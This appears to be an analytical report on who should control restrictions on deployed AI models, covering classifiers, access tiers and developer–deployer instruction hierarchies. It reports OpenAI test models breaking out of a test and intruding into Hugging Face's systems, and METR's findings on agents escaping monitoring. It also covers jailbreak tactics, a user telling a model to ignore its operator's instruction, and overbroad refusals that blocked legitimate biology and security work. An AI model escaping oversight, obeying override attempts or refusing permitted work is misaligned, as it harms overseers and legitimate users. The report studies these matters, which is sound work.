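# Who should hold the authority to restrict a deployed AI model's capabilities

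## What does it mean to restrict a deployed model, and who can do it?

A deployed AI model is one that people outside its maker's laboratory use for real work. Such a model may not do everything it can for every user. For example, a model that can find security flaws in software may do so for a bank's security team but decline when an anonymous account asks. A *restriction* is any measure that stops some or all users from using a capability that a deployed model has. AI companies, their customers and governments each claim some say over restrictions, and in 2026 those claims conflicted publicly.

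For practical purposes, a model is its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The *developer* (for example, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) is the organisation that trains the model and usually controls its weights. A *deployer*, which developers' documents often call an "operator", is a business or public body that uses the model in its own product or work. The *user* is the person who gives the model requests, directly or through a deployer's product.

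A *hosted model* runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The difference matters because most restrictions depend on someone controlling users' access to the weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) pointed out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that once weights are public, they can spread worldwide and cannot be recalled.

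### From the chip to the user

Several companies stand between a chip factory and the person typing a request. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the field into seven stages, five of which matter most for restrictions. Chip makers come first, and there are very few of them. Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, and TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of advanced chips. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing time on those chips. The developer trains the model and often serves it from the same rented hardware. The deployer and the user come after the developer.

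One company can play several of these roles. Google rents out computing, trains models and sells products built on them, so it helps to ask which role a company is playing in a given request.

Control is less precise towards the chip end of the supply chain. A chip is a general-purpose input, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that limits on chip sales constrain medical research as much as weapons work. Cloud companies can at least cut off a customer in real time, much as a bank freezes an account. Deployers work in a defined setting and can best see what a request is for, but each governs only its own product.

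### Kinds of restriction

The mildest kind of restriction is a refusal, where the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The user loses only that answer, and the model often offers a safer alternative.

A classifier is a separate, smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, the version of its most capable 2026 model class made for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic's consumer products by default rerun the request on a less capable model and label the reply to show the switch.

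Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones. Some users also get past them with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that defeats a safeguard. To catch more dangerous requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which gives more assurance but affects more people with innocent requests.

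Access tiers let different people use different amounts of the same model's capabilities. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how three tiers handled a request for a working attack on a publicly known software flaw, meant to check that a repair had worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the request or offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks version numbers. With the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, the same model wrote the attack code but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group, built a tool for doing so and showed that it worked by breaking into a local test machine. OpenAI says it trained the variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Most of the difference between the three answers therefore came from restrictions,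 since ability was roughly constant. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept to this approach with its later Astra model, reserving the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a handful of partners.

Terms of use are contractual restrictions that leave the model's capabilities intact. A determined customer can break them, but may lose the whole account as a penalty, so any ranking by severity is rough. Regional blocks go further and exclude everyone in a place or of a nationality, whatever they want the model for. In the closest recent example, the restriction was based on nationality. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the US government had in effect barred people who were not US nationals from using two Anthropic models. Withdrawal, the most severe kind of restriction, removes access for everyone. *Anthropic blocks all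 customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026 to comply with that government order.

### Ability, right and justification

People arguing about restrictions tend to confuse three questions: whether a party can restrict a model, whether law or contract gives it the right to, and whether it would be justified in doing so.

Having the technical means to restrict a model is different from having the right to do so, and neither guarantees a wise decision. A cloud company has the means to cut off a hospital, though its contract may forbid it. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can lift a restriction without having the right to. A legislature can outlaw an open-weight model and still be unable to reach copies already on private machines. A developer may have both the means and the right and still decide badly. Under its *Cyber Verification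 Program* for vetted security teams, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it finds activity that violates company policy. Customers accept that term when they join, but their acceptance doesn't settle whether a particular withdrawal is wise.

Researchers disagree about whether the ability or the authority to restrict a model is usually lacking. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt agentic AI (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own), analyses incidents where the harm was physical or the system agentic. It finds that the ability to stop the system was usually missing, and the authority to do so less often. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) place more emphasis on authority. They argue that technical control (the practical ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system) gives little protection without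 institutional control, which means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to use that ability.

Both can be right because they concern different systems. A hosted chat model that answers one question at a time is easy to switch off, so the dispute is over who has the right to do it and whether it is justified. When an agent is already working inside other companies' computers, the ability to stop it may be the harder part. The right to stop it still matters, because *The Law of Stop* warns that a system that obeys any plausible order to halt is as easy to hijack as to stop.

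The law can also assign duties to a party that has only partial control over a model. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, report problems and, in specified circumstances, suspend use. A deployer can stop using a hosted model in its own product, but it cannot repair the model or shut it off for anyone else.

### Four powers, and why a warning is not one of them

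Authority over restrictions also has parts, which different parties can hold. One is the power to impose a restriction, and another is the power to lift it, whether for everyone or for one customer. A third is the power to overrule someone else's decision. For example, a government might order a developer to withdraw what it chose to offer, or to supply what it chose to withhold. The fourth is the power to review a decision on appeal, which means hearing complaints from those it affects and being able to change the result.

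Anthropic holds most of the authority to restrict its own deployed models. It imposes the classifiers and decides which customers to relax them for. In the least restricted tier of its cyber program, it shares that decision with the US government, and the two vet each member together, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). A customer's administrator can withhold the relaxed access from colleagues but cannot grant more than Anthropic approved. Users can turn off the automatic rerouting of blocked requests, but the requests stay blocked and the conversation pauses. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, and users can report mistaken blocks through a feedback form. Both routes ask Anthropic to reconsider its own decision, so neither is a full appeal.

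Issuing a warning is not one of the four powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as something held by identifiable people or institutions who can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, and block, halt or limit the action in time to affect the result. Those who hold control must also answer for failing to use it when they should. An outside evaluator who finds a model dangerous and publishes the result has detected a problem and challenged a decision, but the developer can carry on as before. The same is true of an auditor, or of a researcher inside the company whose advice management may ignore. Warnings do persuade people, sometimes quickly, but the restriction itself must come from someone with the authority to impose it.

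Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that the stop works. They call an authority to stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". That demand seems fair, but under their definition people are accountable only for failing to stop something, although a misplaced restriction also does damage.

### A hospital's request

Suppose a hospital's security engineer wants to find flaws in the hospital's scheduling software before a criminal does. The engineer gives the source code to a hosted model and asks it to look for weaknesses. The hospital is the deployer, because it has brought the model into its work, and the engineer is the user. Every party in the chain could stop this request, but at different times and with very different knowledge.

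| Party | How it could stop the request | What it knows at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Refuse to sell the chips, long beforehand | Who bought the hardware |
| Cloud company | Cut off the developer's account, or the hospital's if the hospital buys access through the cloud | Who pays and how much computing they use |
| Government | Order the developer to limit or withdraw the model | What developers and its own agencies report about the model; normally nothing about this hospital |
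| Developer | Trained refusal, classifier, access tier, closing the account | What the model can do, the text of the request and the code; the hospital's identity and purpose only if it has checked them |
| Hospital | Withhold access from the engineer, or forbid the test | Who the engineer is, who owns the software, who authorised the work, which wards depend on the system |
| Engineer | Not send the request, or discard the answer | The purpose of the request |

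Anthropic has published rules detailed enough to show how it would treat the request. It sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders want it. Repairing a flaw that the hospital already knows about is benign. Looking for flaws that other models or tools could also find is low-risk, and Anthropic expects to allow many such requests while still blocking a large fraction. Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it. It also aims to block requests to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real.

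This is awkward for the engineer, who cannot know before the search which sort of flaw the code contains. The hospital would presumably most like to hear about the hard ones. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do high-risk work daily, and that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier has only the request and the files to go on, and an intruder who stole the code could submit the same ones.

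If the classifier fires, either an older model answers the engineer or the conversation is paused. The hospital can then apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Its first tier, Defense Access, covers finding and confirming flaws for defensive purposes. The hospital supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and attests to certain login protections. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. After approval, the hospital's administrator still has to assign the access to the engineer's role or workspace. To stage mock attacks on its systems, the hospital would need the second tier, Red Team Access, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The target for a decision on this tier is two weeks, and reviews have been running late. The third tier, Specialized Access, is for testing things like power grids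 and flight systems, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for it.

The only purpose of this paperwork is to pass the hospital's knowledge of the context to the developer, which can restrict the model.

One way around the problem is to restrict what the model outputs instead of who may use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5, a less restricted sibling of Fable 5, behind a fixed interface. The company wants to reach teams defending hospitals, among others. An engineer would point such a product at the code and get back a list of suggested patches, but couldn't ask the model for an attack. The security vendor is then a second deployer in the chain.

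### Six tests

The hospital's case depends on several qualities of whoever makes the decision. This report tests every claim to authority over a restriction against six of them.

1. Knowledge of the danger. Does the party know what the model could do in hostile hands? Developers usually know most, since they test the model and see attempts at misuse across many customers. They can still be slow to understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's own test agents in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

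2. Knowledge of the context. Does the party know who is asking, for what purpose and with whose permission? The hospital knows this without effort and the developer only after checking.

3. Speed. Can the party act before the harm happens, and undo a mistake before that does harm too? A classifier acts within a single exchange. A two-week review is little use to a hospital that is under attack today.

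4. Reach. How many users, copies and rival models does the decision cover? Anthropic's classifiers cover the models it hosts and no competitor's. A government's order can bind every company in its territory, and stops at the border.

5. Bearing the consequences. Who suffers if the decision is wrong? If a classifier wrongly blocks the scan, the flaw may stay open and patients may pay for it. If it wrongly lets an attacker through, the victim may be another hospital altogether. The defensive stakes are large: Claims Journal reports that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

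6. Accountability, with a right of appeal. Must a named person or body give reasons for the decision, and can someone independent of them reverse it? Under the procedures that Anthropic has published for its cyber program, a hospital that gets a refusal can send better evidence a week later, to Anthropic.

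## What is the case for leaving restrictions to the developer?

The case for leaving restrictions to the developer of a hosted model is mostly practical. The developer already restricts the model every day, holds the weights, usually knows most about what the model can do, and can change a safeguard without asking anyone to install anything. The doubts are about motive and accountability, since the same company sells the model, competes with some of the people it restricts, and rules on complaints about its own decisions.

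### From structured access to deployment corrections

Researchers who worried about misuse of AI used to argue mainly about what to publish. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) thought this debate missed a better option. A model's weights are information that people can copy and pass on, but they are also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane called this structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape the use controls.

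A developer that hosts a model can restrict it more selectively than one that publishes only part of the information needed to run it, because partial publication gives users either enough to do everything or too little to do anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code had the whole chatbot, and everyone else had nothing usable. OpenAI hosted GPT-3, which let it allow some uses, ban others such as spam, and judge the rest case by case. A host can also take back a capability that turns out to be harmful.

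In 2023 Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed an emergency plan for developers to restrict models quickly after release, since testing beforehand will not catch every problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists the options as blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, filtering out a capability, forbidding a type of use, and shutting the model down. The developer should decide in advance who may order a restriction and what triggers one. Customers come to depend on a model, which discourages the developer from withdrawing it even when caution calls for it. The plan therefore includes partial restrictions and fallbacks arranged beforehand, which make it easier to act early.

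### How Anthropic restricts Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that put much of this into practice. Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same underlying model, went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in a partnership called Project Glasswing.

Fable 5 combines trained refusals with classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). At launch, requests the classifiers blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

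Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, and this safety margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks are narrow. Anthropic says a minor one gets the user just past the classifier and into the margin, where requests are unlikely to do harm. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic wants jailbreaks to be slow and expensive enough that it can spot them before anyone uses them at scale, and it doesn't expect to make any model immune.

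In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, yet it beat specialised protein models on a test of this skill. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and legitimate work in biology often looks alarming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

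Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise biology classifier, which it estimated would take weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with nearly all biology queries blocked. As a result, people in other fields got the model sooner and Anthropic could start selling it, but biologists got worse answers.

The company later narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules that separate permitted from restricted content. It also took comments from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that about 85 percent fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model in its tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar change in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, the next version. Users may now search for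 software flaws but not write attacks that exploit them, so the hospital engineer with source code to check would get further than in June. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Google

A classifier can't verify a user's identity, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all added identity checks. At first they disagreed about how many people should have access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. OpenAI wanted to give more defenders access to its tools and offered more capability to users who passed stricter checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

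OpenAI's scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two levels above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for routine defence, such as analysing malware and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for authorised mock attacks and advanced vulnerability research. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue is enough to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so barring an exception, a security researcher who works alone gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, even with a good record.

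OpenAI approves applicants at its discretion, considering their identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved customers may not pass the access on to their own customers, and an administrator must switch it on for particular staff or projects. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* applies the same idea to biology, for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

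Google started its Fairwind Program in September 2026, and *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists conditions that include a background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record. Only internal security teams may use the model, and the organisation must track their use. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs non-customers to a sign-up page.

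These schemes suit organisations that have a legal department, an administrator and a security team, which leaves out many legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that even many well-equipped defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Who should choose how many harmless requests to block?

Even a well-made classifier can have a high refusal rate among legitimate users when harmful requests are rare. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

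Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of the 10,980 blocked requests are harmless.

More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The share of blocks that fall on harmless requests is then *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. In the example, the developer would have to cut *f* from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent for half of all blocks to fall on harmful requests.

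Now suppose the developer widens its safety margin. The classifier catches 99.9 percent of harmful requests but blocks 5 percent of harmless ones.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of blocks that fall on legitimate users | 91% | 98% |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 4,440 for each extra harmful request. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests are. Giving 4,440 people a weaker model's answer seems reasonable if it stops a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it looks absurd if it only prevents a mediocre phishing email.

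Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close an account before the hundredth. Still, this is one reason to keep records across requests, as Anthropic does, instead of relying on an ever wider margin. A better classifier also eases the trade-off. If the developer in the example cut its wrongful blocks by 85 percent and still caught as many harmful requests, it would block about 1,500 harmless requests instead of 9,990.

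The developer should work out what its classifier can achieve, because it has the model, the traffic and the test results. But choosing among the achievable settings means weighing harm to possible victims against losses to legitimate users, and knowing more about the model doesn't entitle a company to decide how much each group should bear. The company is also affected unequally by the two, since a catastrophe traced to its model could ruin it, while most wrongful blocks do it little harm beyond some irritation.

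Sometimes a wrongful block seriously hinders the user. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Its staff asked hosted frontier models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware and finished in hours what usually takes days. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had broken out of a test, so the safeguards had hindered the victim of an attack by a leading developer's own systems. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Hugging Face itself said it was not arguing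 against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have their own model ready before an emergency.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 users knew when a cybersecurity or biology request was blocked. At first, Anthropic handled requests about frontier AI development differently. If a user asked for help building systems to train large models or designing chips for machine learning, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user.

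Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the technical and safety report released with the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists three possible methods. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

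That is roughly 300 requests in a million, far fewer than the harmless requests blocked in the example above. Critics objected to the secrecy of the limits and to whom they affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to tools for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" gave much more weight to the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

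Anthropic had separate reasons for having the limits and for hiding them. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it argued that a technical limit would hold back those most willing to break the terms. It also worried about speeding up AI development elsewhere. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the risk of helping other developers build similarly dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though Anthropic says it is unsure how severe the risk is.

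Anthropic hid the safeguard for practical reasons. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a developer needs time to make it robust. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives.

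This engineering argument has some merit, but the secrecy made the claim about false positives very hard for outsiders to check. A researcher whose training code ran badly could not tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer, and so could not report being restricted by accident. The doubt also spread well beyond the 0.03 percent, since anyone working near the restricted subjects now had a reason to distrust a poor answer.

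Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, attacked the safety argument. If the aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development, he argued, the leading laboratory should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Fortune (2026) quoted his claim that the frontier would then stand still "by definition". That claim is too strong, because rivals could use the model to overtake the leader. But Howard was right that the burden was one-sided. Anthropic's system card gives examples of its own staff using Mythos 5, including in research on steering models. Anyone who accepts limits that bind only outsiders must also accept that Anthropic's safeguards are better than its rivals', and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

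On 10 June, the day after the release, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for cybersecurity and biology, and that software developers who connect to the model directly would get a reason for the refusal. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. The company kept the restriction, although Willison and others wanted it removed.

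### Can the developer judge its own restrictions?

Anthropic's quick reversal supports the case for developers in one respect, because the company could fix its mistake without waiting for a court or a legislature. It had also published enough for readers to find the problem. But no procedure required Anthropic to correct it. The affected researchers had a large audience and the company wanted their goodwill, whereas a small clinic with the same complaint might have waited much longer. Biologists waited about two months for a narrower classifier.

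Developers also don't always know what their models are doing. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of its test models' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The company then paused new training for two weeks and added monitoring. Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5 is better evidence of developers' knowledge. The model's skill with viral shells surprised the company, but it ran the test before release and acted on the result.

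Commercial interests can influence a developer's restrictions in more than one way. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and it also decides which defenders get its strongest tools. When it gave a small group full access to Astra's cyber abilities in September, it said the group included the US government but declined to name the organisations in it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether OpenAI had chosen the members for their need or their commercial value. However, OpenAI's rules say that a purchase alone cannot guarantee access to Daybreak.

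Developers also have a commercial reason to block less, since frustrated customers can leave, as Hugging Face's investigators did. That pressure helps legitimate users, but it also rewards the developer whose safeguards are loosest. OpenAI faced this tradeoff with Astra. Forlini reports that in one test Astra refused 91.5 percent of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, but OpenAI warned that it might refuse legitimate requests too.

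The conflict of interest is greatest when a restriction affects a competitor. Limits on distillation can keep dangerous abilities from spreading to developers with weaker safeguards, but they also protect the investment of the company that imposes them. Limits on help with frontier AI research can serve both purposes too. Since a developer could impose the same restriction for safety or for commercial gain, outsiders can't infer its motive from the decision. A developer that wanted people to believe its safety reasons could let someone without a stake in the market approve such restrictions.

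Complaints also go to the developer. OpenAI tells approved Daybreak users who are unexpectedly blocked to send Support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Google says it will respond to eligible applicants when it can, and its description of Fairwind doesn't mention a way to contest a refusal. The companies may well handle complaints fairly, but nothing in these arrangements lets an outsider overturn their decisions.

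Defenders of developer control can point to three safeguards against abuse. First, developers publish their policies, so users and journalists can hold them to those policies. Second, all of Fable 5's main classifiers now refuse visibly, which lets users notice a restriction and compare experiences. Third, outside evaluators gained much closer access to the companies' work in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

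In October, METR reported several ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. Such work tests the claim that developers know their models best, and it makes concealment harder. But these evaluators look for dangers a developer has missed, so they do less for a hospital that has lost access by mistake and needs someone to find and lift needless restrictions.

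Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. One reply was that giving everyone the weights would not share out that power, because each person could use the model as they liked but would have no say over how others used it. That freedom also wouldn't necessarily help the weak, since an employee gains little from surveillance software that is far more useful to the boss. This is a good argument against assuming that open release is democratic, but it doesn't show that a company should make the rules.

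The second reply concedes more by giving outside bodies a role in setting the rules. Shevlane wanted structured access to be part of a wider system in which governments or independent bodies set standards for who gets which capabilities. One version was a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access. After its dispute with the US government in June, Anthropic moved in the same direction and called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A rule could, for instance, cap the share of harmless medical requests that a classifier may block, and leave developers to build a classifier that meets the cap.

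## How much should the deploying business decide?

The case for giving deployers a say over restrictions starts from the fact that they may know things about their users that the developer doesn't. A hospital, for example, knows why its security engineer wants to test the scheduling software, while the model's developer would have to ask. Developers already give deployers some say through published rules about whose instructions a model should follow. A business can narrow what a model does in its own product almost freely, but it can loosen the developer's restrictions only within limits. Most of the disagreement is about when businesses should be allowed to loosen them.

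### What a deployer may change

A deployer usually instructs a model through a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. The user and the developer may each want something different. OpenAI ranks all three parties' instructions in the "chain of command" in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It announced the current version of the Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

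Each rule in the Spec has a level that determines who can override it. Root rules come only from the Spec, and neither deployers nor users can change them. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by the deployer's and then the user's. Guidelines rank last and are weak defaults that even hints from the context can override. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for a roast and so gets insults that the model would otherwise avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found the order fundamentally unchanged. However, the rule about controlling and reporting the side effects of the model's actions is no longer a root rule, and users can now explicitly waive it.

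Anthropic similarly ranks itself, operators and users, calling them Claude's three principals in *Claude's new constitution*. The full document, *Claude's Constitution*, covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model may follow other rules.

Restricting what a model does is the easiest change for a deployer to make. For example, an airline can tell Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. Anthropic wants Claude to follow instructions like this, even if they look odd, when a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. In this case, customers might mistake a remark about a storm for a forecast of delays. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a maths tutor that a business has told to give hints. If a pupil tells the model to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

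No deployer can foresee every request, so the model has to infer what the business would want. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz discusses a customer-service assistant whose user asks a general coding question. Anthropic would normally want Claude to help, because the business would probably be happy for it to do so.

Deployers have less room to unlock behaviour than to restrict it. A fiction-writing service can ask Claude for violent scenes, but Claude should hold back if the user seems to be a child. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the deployer gets, and Claude should never help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, whatever the business reason. A deployer also cannot turn off Fable 5's classifiers through a system prompt.

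A deployer can also pass some of its latitude on to users. A hospital could tell Claude to believe staff who say they are nurses. A nurse who asked about dangerous doses of a drug would then get a direct answer, while an anonymous member of the public might get a more guarded one. The hospital can't give its staff more latitude than it has itself. It can also restrict what they can change, for instance by fixing the language of Claude's replies.

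Anthropic keeps some protections for users that no deployer can remove. A shop may tell Claude not to handle refunds, but Claude should still tell customers that it can't help with refunds, so they can look elsewhere. Claude should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks, and refuse to help a business collect users' data illegally.

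OpenAI leaves more of this to the deployer. It promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but it only encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle. As the policies are written, someone using another company's product depends more on that company's goodwill if the product runs on an OpenAI model.

The developers wrote the rules that give deploying businesses all of this authority, and they can change those rules without asking the businesses that rely on them.

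### Do models follow the order of instructions?

A deployer's authority to restrict a model has little effect if the model doesn't follow the restrictions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. The system prompt and the user's message both reach the model as text, and only training makes it give one more weight than the other. A persistent or inventive user can sometimes get around the deployer's restrictions.

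Anthropic's 2025 shop experiments show how this can go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company put Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently. But it gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and failed to notice that customers were exploiting its pricing. The shop had lost money by the end of the month.

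Anthropic tried again some months later with better models and oversight tools, and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine.

In both trials, users got things that the deployer's instructions should have denied them. The trials don't reliably show how often models disobey deployers, because each involved a single shop, the models are now old, and some of the losses came from poor commercial judgement rather than a clear conflict of instructions. A proper test would give a model the same instruction many times, with and without a user who contradicts it, and compare the results. Still, the second trial should worry deployers, because a system that had performed well with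 the developer's staff failed with another organisation's staff.

A business that can't tolerate such failures needs limits outside the model. A shop can set a minimum price in its checkout software, for example, which blocks a lower price even if a customer persuades the model to offer one. The deployer can set such limits on its own, and they work with any developer's model.

### When the law makes a deployer responsible

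The EU's AI Act divides responsibility among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses that system. Most of the duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, which include software for deciding which emergency patients a hospital treats first.

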